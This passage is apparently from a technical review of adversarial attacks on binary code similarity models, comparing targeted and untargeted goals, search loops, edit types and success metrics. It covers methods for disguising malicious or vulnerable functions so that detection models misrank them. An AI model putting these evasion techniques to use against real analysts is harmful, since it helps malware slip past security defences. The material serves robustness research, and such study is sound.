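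The untargeted attack still requires a larger turn than the targeted one if a model rescales cosines to run from 0 to 1 instead of using the raw cosine. With the same three scores, the targeted attack then requires a turn of 51.9° and the untargeted attack 90°.

*Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference in difficulty similarly. An untargeted attack only has to push the input across "any nearby decision boundary", while a targeted attack has to guide it to a region chosen in advance. For an identical pair, "nearby" may be the wrong word. In the illustration, the untargeted attack has to move the input further, and its advantage is that it can do so in any direction.

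An experiment by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues supports this explanation. They applied random edits to functions without feedback from the models, then used each altered function to search a pool of 128. The untargeted test measures the share of the function's four compiled versions that fall outside the top ten, and the targeted test measures the share of another function's four versions that get into the top ten. Averaged over eight models, random edits raised the untargeted figure from about 14% to 50%, but the targeted figure only from 7.1% to 7.5%. The top-ten rule favours the untargeted attack, since 118 of the 128 places are outside the top ten. But the rule doesn't explain why so many random edits barely helped the targeted attack, a result the geometry predicts.

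The edit counts also show that a larger angle doesn't necessarily take more editing. In the 2023 study, successful black-box attacks on SAFE inserted about 8 instructions on average when untargeted and about 25 when targeted, with the same limit of 60.

Untargeted attacks are therefore probably easier because they can move the embedding in any direction, although the illustration simplifies a good deal. Real edits don't push an embedding equally in all directions, and the embeddings of real functions aren't spread evenly. If they were, dissimilar pairs would have an average cosine near 0, not 0.37.

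### A targeted success need not be an untargeted one

With labels, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but this isn't true of similarity scores. In the second row of the table, the altered function scores 0.80 against f₂, which is enough for a targeted success, but it still scores 0.85 against its original, far above the 0.5 limit for an untargeted success.

A targeted success guarantees an untargeted one only if f₁ and f₂ start at least 96.9° apart, which means a cosine of −0.12 or lower. This is because a targeted attack can succeed with the altered function as much as 36.9° from f₂, while an untargeted attack succeeds only if the altered function is at least 60° from f₁. The average dissimilar pair has a much higher cosine, 0.37.

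This matters to an attacker who wants to pass off a malicious function as a trusted one. If the analyst's pool also contains the malicious original, the function in the second row still matches that original better than it matches the trusted function. To hide the malicious function, the attacker has to meet both conditions, as in the third row.

This also means that, with similarity scores, the definitions don't require the untargeted success rate to be at least as high as the targeted one. If untargeted attacks succeed more often against a similarity model, that result depends on the model, the thresholds and the attacks.

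### Unlike itself, or unlike all its variants

In some studies, the attacker must do more than lower the function's similarity score against the original. Chen and colleagues describe the untargeted goal as reducing a function's similarity to its variants. In the 2024 study, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues require the attacker to make the function as different as possible from both its original form and all its variants. Their pool contains four compiled versions of the function, including the unaltered original, and they count how many of these the attack pushes out of the top-K.

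This looser definition of the pair is closer to how analysts work, because someone looking for a copied or vulnerable function may only have a version from a different compiler. But it loses most of the identical pair's guarantees, since variants can differ in length and control flow, their scores usually start below 1, and the gradients of those scores are generally nonzero.

Some cases also count as successes before the attack. With a pool of 128 and a top-ten cutoff, at least one of the four versions was already outside the top ten in 34.61% of cases, averaged over the eight models. At least two were outside in 16.84% of cases, at least three in 3.88%, and all four in 0.15%.

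The last figure is so low because one of the four is the function itself, which is normally its own best match. The figure is above zero only because of Gemini, which represents functions so coarsely that ten or more others probably share the original's embedding. An identical pair always starts with the highest possible score, but other functions can tie with the original and be ranked above it.

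Moving away from the original doesn't guarantee moving away from its variants, either. The models in the 2023 study gave similar pairs an average score of 0.79, which corresponds to an angle of 37.8° if the score is again a raw cosine. An attack that turns the embedding by 60° straight towards a variant at that distance overshoots it by 22.2°. The altered function then scores 0.50 against its original, which counts as an untargeted success, but 0.93 against the variant, which is higher than before the attack. A 60° turn in a random direction would usually reduce the score against the variant to about 0.4. The risk is greater for edits that imitate the effects of another compiler or optimization level.

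## How are the test pairs built for each goal?

An untargeted test needs only a source function, since the attack tries to make the modified function look different from the original. A targeted test also needs a second function for the modified one to resemble. In one study, changing how this second function was chosen raised the success rate on the same model by more than 20 percentage points.

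### Single pairs

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues took functions from six open-source C projects, including the download tool curl and the encryption library OpenSSL. They compiled everything with gcc at O0, dropped functions with fewer than six instructions, and built three sets of 500 pairs from the rest.

For the *random* set, the study drew both functions of each pair at random. Their lengths differ by 135.27 instructions on average and by 1,345 at most. For the *length-matched* set (called "Balanced" in the study), it only accepted pairs of functions whose lengths were within 10 instructions of each other, and the average difference is 5.47. The untargeted set reuses the 500 source functions from the random set and pairs each one with itself.

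Within each targeted set, a function can be the source only once but the target several times, so an unusually easy target may count more than once.

The targeted and untargeted attacks start from the same 500 functions, so the untargeted attack's higher success rate can't be due to easier-to-edit functions. This reasoning doesn't apply to the length-matched set, which the researchers sampled separately.

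Functions in the length-matched set still differ in control flow, by 7.5 basic blocks on average, compared with 17.8 in the random set.

The researchers used the same method on 63 functions from the leaked code of the Mirai malware. They paired each function with a harmless one from the random set for the targeted test, and with itself for the untargeted test. With so few functions, a single success changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

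### A query and a pool

The later study by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues tests search instead of single scores, with 1,000 cases for each goal. Every case has a pool, a set V of four variants inside that pool, and a query function for the attacker to edit. To build a pool of 128, the researchers drew 32 functions at random and included all four compiled versions of each. Other pools ranged from 32 to 1,000 functions.

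In a targeted case, the query comes from outside V, and the attacker tries to make it imitate the functions in V so that they enter the top-K. In an untargeted case, the query is itself a member of V, and the attacker tries to push the functions in V out of the top-K.

An untargeted pool always contains four right answers, one of which is the unaltered query. A targeted pool usually contains none, because the researchers drew the query from their whole collection and not from the pool. The query's true variants therefore don't compete for places in the top ten. An analyst who already had the malicious original on file would be harder to fool, because if all four of its versions stayed in the top ten, they would leave six places for everything else.

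### Complex functions only

Chen and colleagues used the same eight software projects but picked only complex functions and ran only targeted attacks. Their 100 queries are 25 source functions, each compiled in four ways. For each query, they picked another function at random and used its four variants as targets. The average query length ranges from 411 instructions (clang at O0) to 775 (clang at O3), compared with about 100 in the study by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues.

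The results rest on only 25 functions, because four versions of one function are not independent tests. With so few functions, small differences between attacks mean little. Against SAFE, with a pool of 128, the new attack brought at least one target into the top five for 81% of queries, three queries more than the 78% for the older attack it was meant to improve on.

Choosing complex functions may also have made the targets more similar to the queries than you would expect from a random draw. For 41% to 67% of the queries, depending on the model, at least one target was in the top five before any editing. On the same four models, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues found only 14% to 24%, even though they counted the top ten. These models probably score large functions as similar to each other when most functions in the pool are small.

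### What length matching changes

The 2023 study attacked SAFE, Gemini and Graph Matching Network (GMN). GMN compares two control-flow graphs by looking for matching nodes, whereas Gemini embeds each function separately. Each cell below gives the targeted success rate on random pairs, followed by the rate on length-matched pairs.

| Model | Black-box, up to 15 new instructions | Black-box, up to 60 new instructions | White-box, best setting |
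|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 37.13% → 61.01% | 60.68% → 83.43% | 21.76% → 27.35% |
| GMN | 31.13% → 36.47% | 59.68% → 51.68% | 38.32% → 55.89% |
| Gemini | 15.77% → 15.17% | 27.54% → 21.96% | 31.60% → 36.60% |

SAFE became much easier to fool with the black-box attack at every limit on new instructions. It reads a function as a sequence of instructions, and adding 60 instructions can't make up a difference of 135.

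The researchers conclude that whether length matching helps depends on the model. In the table, this also appears to depend on the size of the edit. On GMN, matching helped an attacker who could add 15 instructions and hurt one who could add 60. The drop on Gemini is weaker evidence because, with 500 pairs in each set, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

The researchers looked at the successful attacks by hand and found that most came from pairs whose graphs started with similar numbers of nodes. That can't explain why matching sometimes hurts, since the length-matched pairs are also closer in node count.

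This may be because the attack can only add code. In a random pair, the target is often larger than the source, so each added block brings their sizes closer. In a length-matched pair, the sizes start out nearly equal, so a large edit can increase the size difference.

The white-box column also needs care because its rates come from the best setting for each set of pairs. Against Gemini, the best setting was 20 added branches on random pairs but 5 on length-matched pairs. With 20 branches on both, the rate fell slightly, from 31.60% on random pairs to 29.94% on length-matched pairs.

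Untargeted tests can't examine the effect of length differences, because the two functions in an identical pair always have the same length. The measured gap in success rate between untargeted and targeted attacks therefore depends on which targeted pairs are used for comparison. The untargeted black-box attack on SAFE succeeded 90.62% of the time, which is 30 percentage points above the targeted rate for random pairs but only 7 above the targeted rate for length-matched pairs.

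This affects how people should quote the study. The journal version, which Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues published in *IEEE Access* in October 2024, keeps the random set (renamed "Targ") and the untargeted set but drops the length-matched set. The best targeted result on SAFE is 83.43% in the 2023 version's introduction and 60.68% in the journal version's, but SAFE didn't become more robust between the two.

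The journal version looks at source length instead. Longer sources tended to end up less similar to their targets, with correlations of −0.38 on SAFE, −0.25 on Gemini and −0.22 on GMN. In these tests, SAFE took only the first 150 instructions of each function as input, and sources shorter than that were the most likely to reach a score near 1.

### Which function to imitate

Testing with random targets measures how hard imitation is on average, but a real attacker may face an easier or harder task. Someone who wants malware to pass for any trusted function can try many and keep the easiest, while someone who has to replace a particular function must imitate that one, however hard it is. With code2vec, the easiest names were far easier to target than the hardest, and there is no reason to expect functions to vary less.

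Chen and colleagues' hand-picked pairs show the same thing on a small scale. The researchers used code containing known types of bug to attack jTrans, a language-model-style network that reads instructions and tracks jumps. Starting from code with a stack-based buffer overflow, they targeted two other bug types. The starting scores were almost equal, at 0.870 and 0.867, but the attack reached 0.977 for one target and only 0.908 for the other.

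Some attacks also work only with certain targets. Kelpie, the attack in *Attacking the First-Principle*, adds branches and loops that never run so that the source's control flow matches the target's. The target must therefore have more control structures than the source. Either function in a random pair is equally likely to have more, so at least half of such pairs would be unusable. The researchers don't consider this a major limitation, because an attacker can pick a sufficiently complex target. That's reasonable for a real attack, but the restriction makes Kelpie hard to compare with attacks tested on random pairs.

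The target also needs to be unrelated to the source, since a high score between two functions that do similar things isn't clearly a mistake. Choosing pairs by hand doesn't guarantee this. Chen and colleagues chose clearly different bug types, such as a buffer overflow and an integer overflow, but functions with different types of bug can still serve similar purposes.

At the other extreme, one of Kelpie's case studies disguises a vulnerable function as its own patched version. A patch often changes only a few lines, so the two functions may look alike before the attack starts. Kelpie's definition of success also requires the disguised function to stop matching the vulnerable original. Although the attack is targeted, this untargeted part may be harder than matching the patched version.

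### Which versions of the original count

For an untargeted attack, researchers instead choose which versions of the source the altered function must no longer match. The 2023 study used only the unaltered original, as did *Enhancing Learning-Based Binary Code Similarity Detection Model through Adversarial Training* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024), whose attack is a white-box version of FuncFooler. Such a test doesn't cover other compiled forms that an analyst may have.

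Capozzi, Tang and colleagues covered more of these forms, using gcc and clang at both O0 and O3. Uhm and colleagues compiled their programs at all four levels from O0 to O3, but only with clang, so their collection can't be used to test whether an altered function still matches a gcc build.

Adding more compiled versions of a function doesn't always make a test stricter. *EXHIB* (2026), a benchmark for function similarity models, warns that some optimization levels barely change the compiled code, which inflates a model's scores. If a test already includes a function's O3 version, an O2 version may be nearly a duplicate.

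A test could also include other programmers' solutions to the same problem, as well as variants. Jia, Wu and colleagues measured how well three models recognize such solutions without an attack, using queries compiled at O2 and a pool of 500 functions compiled at O3. On average, the models ranked the same function in the top ten 76% of the time, but other implementations only 63% of the time. An untargeted test that counted other implementations would therefore credit the attacker with many failures that happen without an attack.

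The number of versions matters far more for targeted attacks. With a pool of 128, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues pushed at least one of the four versions out of the top ten in 98.01% of untargeted cases and all four in 92.76%. In targeted cases, they brought at least one version into the top ten in 74.42% of cases, but all four in only 39.88%. Versions compiled at O0 and O3 can look very different, so a function that resembles one version may not resemble the rest, while a function that has moved far from one has usually moved away from the others too.

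### Both test sets from the same ten functions

Suppose a researcher compiles ten C functions with gcc at O0, and the compiled functions have 20, 24, 40, 45, 80, 88, 150, 160, 300 and 310 instructions. These ten are the sources for both goals, and both goals have the same limit on edits. The researcher also compiles each function with gcc at O3 and with clang at O0 and O3, which gives 40 compiled functions.

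The untargeted set has ten cases, one for each source. After each attack, the researcher records the altered function's score against the original and against the three other versions. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and the scores are 0.41 for the original and 0.46, 0.48 and 0.63 for the others. The attack succeeds if only the original counts, but fails if all four versions count, because 0.63 is above the limit.

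For the targeted set, the researcher pairs each of the ten functions, as the source, with each of the other nine. This gives 90 pairs, because any two functions form two pairs, one with each as the source. If the two shortest functions both copy strings, a high score between them may be correct, so the researcher removes their two pairs. The remaining 88 pairs differ in length by 124 instructions on average. Eight of them are length-matched, such as 40 with 45 instructions and 300 with 310, and differ by about 8 on average.

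The targeted attack on the gcc O0 versions might then give these invented results:

| How the result counts targets | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, averaged | 36 of 88 pairs | 41% |
| Length-matched targets only | 5 of 8 pairs | 63% |
| Easiest target for each source | 8 of 10 sources | 80% |
| Hardest target for each source | 1 of 10 sources | 10% |

All four rates describe the same attack on the same model, so a paper that reported only one could make imitation look easy or nearly impossible, depending on which one.

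## How does the goal change the search for an adversarial function?

Published attacks on similarity models mostly use the same search for both goals. They make many small edits, score each result with the model, and keep an edit if it improves the score. The goal changes only what counts as an improvement, but this affects which edits work and how hard it is to turn a good solution into real code.

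### The loop both goals share

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues described a simple version in 2023. At its largest setting, the attack adds 20 empty branches to the source function, none of which ever runs. It then repeats these steps:

1. Try each of 400 candidate instructions in each branch.
2. Get the model's similarity score for every resulting function.
3. Keep the edit with the best score nine times out of ten, and a lesser one otherwise.
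4. Stop if the score passes the success threshold or the function has 60 new instructions.

One round tests 20 × 400 = 8,000 edited functions. A full run can need 480,000 scores, so it matters that the researchers allowed unlimited queries.

The search usually takes the best edit, but with probability ε = 0.1 it takes a lesser one. This rule, called *ε-greedy*, helps the search escape dead ends, where no single edit improves the score but two together would. The pseudocode in both studies led by Capozzi swaps the two cases and takes the best edit only with probability ε, so the text is the better guide for rebuilding the attack.

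A targeted attack searches for the f_adv with the highest sim(f_adv, f₂), and an untargeted attack searches for the one with the lowest sim(f₁, f_adv). The rest of the loop stays the same.

The researchers' refinement, *Spatial Greedy*, also works for both goals. After each round, it replaces the 400 candidate instructions with a new set, mostly random but partly similar to those that just worked well. Compared with using a fixed list, this raised the success rate by an average of 2.26 percentage points for targeted attacks on random pairs and 1.75 points for untargeted attacks.

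### Several versions at once

In the 2024 study, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues gave the attacker four versions of a function to approach or avoid, so the loop needs a way to combine four scores into one. For a targeted attack, it looks for the altered function that maximizes

(lowest similarity to any function in V) − λ × (change in length ÷ original length)

V is the set of four target versions, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalizes long edits. Raising the lowest score makes sense because the hardest form of the attack has to bring all four versions into the top ten.

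The paper gives only this formula and says that the untargeted case needs "minor adjustments". We can derive it from the goal. The attacker now wants all four versions of the source out of the top ten, and the one most likely to stay is the most similar one. The untargeted search should therefore minimize

(highest similarity to any function in V) + λ × (change in length ÷ original length)

Flipping the sign of the targeted formula wouldn't work because it would push away the version that is already least similar and reward long edits instead of penalizing them.

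The invented scores below show how the two formulas choose between edits when λ is 0.

| Goal and edit | Similarity to the four versions | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, before | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.31 | lowest: 0.31 |
| Targeted, edit A | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.30 | lowest: 0.30 |
| Targeted, edit B | 0.60, 0.57, 0.54, 0.42 | lowest: 0.42 |
| Untargeted, before | 1.00, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 | highest: 1.00 |
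| Untargeted, edit C | 0.98, 0.55, 0.50, 0.20 | highest: 0.98 |
| Untargeted, edit D | 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.60 | highest: 0.82 |

The targeted search prefers B, although A raises the average far more. The untargeted search prefers D, although C lowers the average far more.

An untargeted search always starts with the unaltered original as the most similar version, with a score of 1, so at first it behaves like an attack on an identical pair. After edit D, another version scores higher than the original, so the next round tries to lower that version's score instead. This keeps the attacker from moving away from the original only to end up close to one of its variants.

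An attacker who needs only one target version in the top ten would do better with edit A. The study also reports how often at least one version reached the top ten, but its search wasn't designed for that goal. A search designed for it might succeed more often.

The length penalty hurts the targeted search more. On three models, raising its weight, λ, from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average success rate from 95.76% to 77.39% for untargeted attacks and from 52.77% to 27.74% for targeted ones.

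### Which edits each goal needs

The 2024 attack can make four kinds of edit. To choose where to edit, it temporarily removes each instruction, measures how much the score changes, and edits only at the 50 positions with the largest effect. It does this for 30 rounds even if it succeeds sooner, so the easier goal takes no less time to pursue. Runs averaged about 26 minutes for either goal.

The researchers also ran the attack with one kind of edit at a time against Gemini, SAFE and jTrans. The table gives the average share of the four versions that ranked outside the top ten (untargeted) or inside it (targeted), with a pool of 128 and no length penalty. The first row is calculated from the study's starting rates for the same three models.

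| Edits allowed | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 7.6% |
| Reordering instructions | 17.44% | 7.62% |
| Splitting blocks | 47.31% | 12.56% |
| Adding code that never runs | 88.39% | 32.27% |
| Adding code whose effects are undone | 96.17% | 37.40% |
| All four | 95.76% | 52.77% |

For an untargeted attacker, adding code whose effects are undone worked as well by itself as all four kinds of edit together, but for a targeted attacker it achieved only about two thirds of their combined improvement.

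This is what you'd expect if imitation requires matching several features at once. Adding instructions to an existing block changes the block's content but not the control-flow graph, while splitting a block changes the graph but hardly changes the content. Either change can make a function look different, but making it look like a particular function may take both.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Under the study's settings, the full attack can test about 2,100 edits per round, of which 1,000 add code whose effects are undone. When the researchers tested that type of edit alone, they still allowed only 1,000 per round. Some of the benefit of combining edits may therefore come from having about twice as many tries.

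Reordering instructions barely helped with either goal. Against jTrans it backfired, and the share of versions outside the top ten fell from 19.2% before the attack to 14.67% after it. This can happen because the search lowers the highest similarity score, which doesn't guarantee a worse rank for every version. Larger reorderings can work much better, as Uhm and colleagues found when they shuffled whole basic blocks.

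None of the four edits can remove a basic block, which limits targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. Adding blocks can always make a function look different from its original, but it can't make the function match a target that has fewer blocks. The researchers showed this effect with a simple comparison method that uses no machine learning and looks only at how many basic blocks each function has. The untargeted attack moved 82.77% of versions out of the top ten, but the targeted attack moved only 27.17% into it.

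### Turning a gradient into code

A white-box attacker can use the model's gradient instead of testing thousands of edits. The 2023 attack by Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues fills the added branches with random content, then repeatedly adjusts it using the gradient. As with the gradient steps on code2vec, the goal determines whether the attack raises or lowers the model's loss. A separate penalty keeps the edit small in both cases.

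The adjusted content may not correspond to any code, which is the inverse feature mapping problem again. For Gemini, the attack calculates how many instructions of each of five types to add to a block. Suppose the ideal additions are 2.4 arithmetic instructions and −1.3 calls. Because it can't add a negative number of calls, the attack forbids negative values, and it rounds the others to whole numbers at the end. The real block might get two arithmetic instructions and no calls, and the model may score it quite differently from the ideal one.

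For SAFE, the attack moves the vectors of the added instructions. The moved vectors usually end up between those of real instructions, so the attack replaces each one with the nearest real instruction's vector.

The researchers reran the attack without this step, allowing any numbers and any vectors, to measure how much the step reduces the attack's success. The table compares the results with the best rates for real code, using random pairs for the targeted attack.

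| What the attack may produce | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Any vector | 86.03–99.81% | 97.01–100% |
| Real code, Gemini | 31.60% | 39.52% |
| Real code, GMN | 38.32% | 84.63% |
| Real code, SAFE | 21.76% | 88.42% |

When the attack doesn't have to produce real code, both goals are nearly always achievable, and their success rates differ by at most 14 points. On SAFE, requiring real code lowers the targeted attack's success rate by at least 64 points and the untargeted attack's by at most 12, and the gap between them becomes 67 points. So there are inputs that would make almost any function pass for almost any other, but an attacker often can't find a real program that produces them. Meng and colleagues had the same problem in many of their failed attempts to imitate another author.

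The result also refines the earlier explanation that untargeted attacks are easier because they can move the embedding in any direction. The gradient supplies the direction a targeted attack needs, so having to move in one particular direction isn't much of an obstacle in itself. But rounding then shifts the embedding away from that direction. An untargeted attack can probably tolerate the shift because many other directions also work, while a targeted attack may miss its target.

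This explanation fits SAFE and GMN but not Gemini, where requiring real code lowered both attacks' success rates by more than 50 points. Gemini's output may be hard to change by adding code, since even the black-box untargeted attack succeeded only 53.89% of the time.

Rounding can't be the whole explanation either. The black-box loop never rounds, because it tests only real instructions, yet its untargeted success rates with Spatial Greedy were 26 to 32 points higher than its targeted ones on random pairs. On SAFE, it also beat the white-box attack, which uses the gradient but has to round, by 39 points when targeted but only 2 when untargeted.

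In the test without constraints, the success rate can't show whether one attack is harder than the other when both succeed almost every time. The test also allowed negative instruction counts on Gemini and GMN, which no added code can reproduce.

### A search built for hiding

FuncFooler, the 2022 attack by Jia, Tang and colleagues, is purely untargeted, so its search can be much less careful. It first finds the basic blocks that lie on every path through the source function, then inserts code only in those blocks.

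FuncFooler then tests instructions from the least similar functions in the pool by pasting many copies of each at a single position. It uses a fifth as many copies as the function has instructions, so a 100-instruction function gets 20. Each instruction's score is how many places the true match drops in the ranking, so a fall from 1st to 41st scores 40.

FuncFooler keeps the high-scoring instructions and inserts them at random positions in the chosen blocks, correcting their side effects. It stops once the original function drops out of the top five. Unlike the greedy loop, it doesn't look for the best edit at each step. This can work for hiding a function, because the function can move in any direction away from the original.

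The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to between 2.43% and 8.34%, depending on the model and the collection of programs. All three models fell below 5%, the figure quoted earlier from the paper's introduction, on only one of the two collections.

Choosing instructions and positions well was essential in tests on Asm2Vec, a model that learns from random walks through the control-flow graph. Accuracy stayed at about 90% or above with random instructions, and was still 83% to 85% with well-chosen instructions but no restriction on where to put them.

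These results seem to conflict with the 2024 finding that random edits push half of a function's versions out of the top ten. But FuncFooler could lengthen a function by at most a fifth and couldn't change its graph, while the random edits had neither restriction. Hiding a function may be easy in almost any direction only when the attacker can edit freely. The choice of position may also matter less for models other than Asm2Vec, where every complete walk through a function passes through the blocks that FuncFooler chooses.

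### Searches that first ask where to edit

The targeted attack by Chen and colleagues (2025) keeps the greedy loop but finds the important positions with *explainers*, tools that estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. It uses them instead of removing every instruction in turn, which is slow for long functions.

For SAFE and jTrans, the explainer is LIME. It makes many copies of the function's features, replaces random parts of each copy with the features of an instruction that does nothing, and records the scores. It then fits a linear formula to the results. Features with large weights matter most to the score, and the attack edits the instructions they came from. Gemini and GMN need an explainer that works on graphs.

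After each round, the attack finds the target version now least similar to the altered function and applies the explainer to that version next. As before, the goal is to raise the lowest score.

The explainers helped more with speed than with success. On Gemini, they cut the time for choosing positions from 451 seconds to 33, but the whole attack still took 59 minutes instead of 65 because most of the time goes into testing edits. On SAFE, they saved less than three seconds of a 46-minute attack. With a pool of 128, the share of queries that brought at least one target into the top five rose from 82% to 91% on jTrans and from 63% to 67% on Gemini. These gains in success were measured on only 25 underlying functions.

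The version published in July 2026, *Unveiling the Fragility of Binary Code Similarity Detection via Targeted Attacks* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, makes a more modest claim. It reports "comparable or higher" success rates and emphasizes speed, with positions chosen up to 63.66 times faster.

That version also adds an edit specifically for targeted attacks, which inserts a branch that never runs and whose content steers the function towards the target. This fills a gap in the original design, because an explainer can show which instructions matter to the score, but an attacker imitating a function also has to know what to put there. For jTrans, the 2025 attack even discards the sign of each weight, so it uses only how strongly an instruction affects the score, not whether the instruction raises or lowers it.

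Wei and Shu (2026, online November 2025) use a similar measure of importance for the opposite goal in *Gradient-Guided Assembly Instruction Relocation for Adversarial Attacks Against Binary Code Similarity Detection*. Their attack, AIMA, is untargeted because it lowers the similarity between a function and its altered version.

AIMA calculates the gradient of the score with respect to each piece of each instruction and uses the gradient's length to measure that piece's importance. It then finds the run of neighbouring instructions with the highest total importance and moves it out of the function, leaving a jump in its place. The program still executes the moved code, but a disassembler no longer shows it as part of the function, so it is missing from the input of a model that uses the disassembled function.

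The length of a gradient, like an unsigned weight, doesn't indicate direction, but it is enough for an attacker who only wants to remove whatever the model relies on most. The calculation needs a second version of the function that already differs from the original, because the gradient is zero when the two are identical.

AIMA lowered similarity scores by up to 35.8% on the models it attacked, which included jTrans. If the score started at 1, the largest drop would leave about 0.64, too high to count as a success under the 0.5 threshold from the 2023 study. But that threshold was chosen for other models. When Chen and colleagues tested jTrans on OpenSSL, the functions in a pool had an average similarity of 0.876 to their targets, so 0.64 may already be very low for this model.

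Moving code out of sight could also help a targeted attacker, because it makes a function look shorter, which adding code can't do. AIMA would then have to choose which code to move based on whether removing it makes the function more like the target, not just on how much the model relies on it.

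## How is success measured, and when can the two rates be compared?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated condition. For similarity models, the condition is a threshold for the similarity score or a rank in the search results. Either condition can be stricter for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones, or the reverse, and how much stricter depends on the thresholds and ranks the researchers choose.

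### Choosing a score threshold

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues based their 2023 thresholds, 0.8 for targeted attacks and 0.5 for untargeted attacks, on scores for pairs already known to be similar or dissimilar. Similar pairs averaged 0.79, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.15, and dissimilar pairs averaged 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Each threshold is more than one standard deviation from the average for the pairs the attack has to disguise, which are dissimilar for targeted attacks and similar for untargeted attacks.

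By this measure, the targeted threshold is stricter. It is 2.5 standard deviations above the average score for dissimilar pairs, and a pair that reaches it scores as high as the average similar pair. The untargeted threshold of 0.5 is only 1.9 standard deviations below the average score for similar pairs, and a pair at that threshold still scores higher than the average dissimilar pair. An equally strict untargeted threshold would be about 0.41. The study plots results for a range of thresholds, but the untargeted ones go no lower than 0.46.

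If the scores of dissimilar pairs follow a bell curve with the average and spread above, about 0.6% of them would be higher than 0.8, and about 22% higher than 0.5. In a search of 128 functions, one that scores 0.8 against the query would then rank first or second, while one that scores 0.5 would rank about 29th. In a search of 32 functions, one that scores 0.5 would rank about eighth, so an analyst who reads the top ten would still find a function that counts as hidden under the threshold.

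A threshold chosen for one model may also be useless for another. In one test, Chen and colleagues edited five vulnerable functions from OpenSSL so that jTrans would rate them as similar to harmless ones. The five pairs started with scores between 0.84 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.8 would have counted every one as a success before any editing. The researchers instead compared each score with the pool average of 0.876. Their attack raised the average score of the five pairs from 0.869 to 0.917. But two of the five functions were above the pool average before the attack, and a function can score above average without ranking near the top.

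### How far the score moved

A success rate doesn't show how much an attack changed the score. For targeted attacks, the 2023 study therefore also reports a *normalised increase*, which divides the actual increase by the largest one possible:

(final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The study illustrates this with three pairs. The last column works out the increase for each pair.

| Starting score | Final score | Success at 0.8? | Normalised increase |
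|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.75 | No | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | Yes | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | Yes | 0.85 |

Two of the three attacks succeed, a rate of 67%. The study averages the other measures over successful attacks only, which gives an average final score of 0.91 and an average normalised increase of 0.81. Including the failed attack would lower the average increase to 0.73.

The normalised increase can help identify successes on pairs that already scored close to the threshold. In the largest black-box attack on Gemini with random pairs, the successful cases had an average final score of 0.86 and an average normalised increase of 0.27. A single pair with those values would have started at 0.81, already above the threshold. Averages can't give exact starting scores, but many of the successes on Gemini probably started close to 0.8. The white-box attack reached the same final score with an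 increase of 0.62, which implies a starting score of about 0.63. The researchers also suspect that their black-box attack works best on pairs that are already similar. They plot the share of pairs that pass the threshold before any attack, but call it marginal and leave it out of the rest of their analysis.

For untargeted attacks, the study reports a *normalised decrease*, the fall in the score divided by its starting value. An identical pair starts with a score of 1, so its decrease is 1 minus the final score and adds no new information. The results for the simple greedy attack on SAFE probably contain an error. The study gives decreases of 0.40 to 0.45, but a pair whose score falls from 1 to 0.5 or below must have a decrease of at least 0.5.

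The final scores are also weak evidence of how far an attack could have gone. The black-box search stops once it passes the threshold, so an attack with a final score of 0.48 on Gemini might have reached 0.3 if the search had continued.

### Success by rank

In the 2024 study, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful "at i" if at least i of the four target variants are in the top-K. An untargeted attack succeeds at i if at least i of the source's four variants are outside the top-K. Each goal therefore has four success rates, one for each i from 1 to 4.

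The study combines the four rates into a *weighted rate*, in which each variant on the right side of the cutoff adds 0.25 to the attack's score. This weighted rate equals the average of the four rates. For example, an attack that brings three target variants into the top ten scores 0.75, and it counts as a success at 1, 2 and 3 but not at 4, which also averages to 0.75. The table shows the targeted results for a pool of 128 and a top ten, averaged over eight models.

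| Number of variants (i) | At least i in the top ten | Exactly i in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.42% | 10.36% |
| 2 | 64.06% | 14.21% |
| 3 | 49.85% | 9.97% |
| 4 | 39.88% | 39.88% |

The average of the middle column is 57.05%, and the study reports 57.06%, a difference due to rounding.

Chen and colleagues give a different formula for the weighted rate, which multiplies the four rates by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and adds the results. This is correct only if each rate counts cases with exactly i variants, as in the last column, where it also gives 57.05%. With the middle column it gives 128%, an impossible success rate. Their own rates count cases with at least i variants, since the four rates for SAFE with a pool of 128 add up to more than 100%. The plain average is therefore the correct way to recalculate their weighted rates.

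Two attacks can have the same weighted rate but differ in ways that matter to an attacker. An attack that always brings two of the four variants into the top ten scores 50%, and so does one that brings in all four half the time and none otherwise. Only the first always gets at least one variant into the top ten. An attacker who wants to pass for a trusted function may need only one match, while one who wants to hide a function has to push out every version the analyst has. The fairest comparison for those two attackers is between targeted success at 1 and untargeted success at 4. In the study's main test, this comparison narrows the gap between the goals from 39 percentage points to 18.

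For untargeted attacks, the weighted rate is also the model's ordinary error rate, which is 1 minus recall. *Recall* is the share of a function's true variants that the search finds in the top-K. The attack reduced average recall from 0.86 to 0.04, so the weighted rate rose from about 14% to 96%.

### What K and the pool size change

A larger K makes a targeted attack easier because there are more places for the target variants to fill. It makes an untargeted attack harder because the source's variants have to fall further. With a pool of 128, raising K from 5 to 10 increased the targeted rate from 41% to 57%. Raising K from 10 to 100 cut the untargeted rate from 96% to 50%.

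A larger pool has the opposite effects. Suppose that 5% of all functions rank above a certain variant after an attack. In a pool of 128, that is about six functions, so the variant ranks about seventh and is in the top ten. In a pool of 512, it is about 26, so the variant is outside the top ten. The larger pool therefore turns a success into a failure if the variant is a target, and a failure into a success if it is one of the source's own variants.

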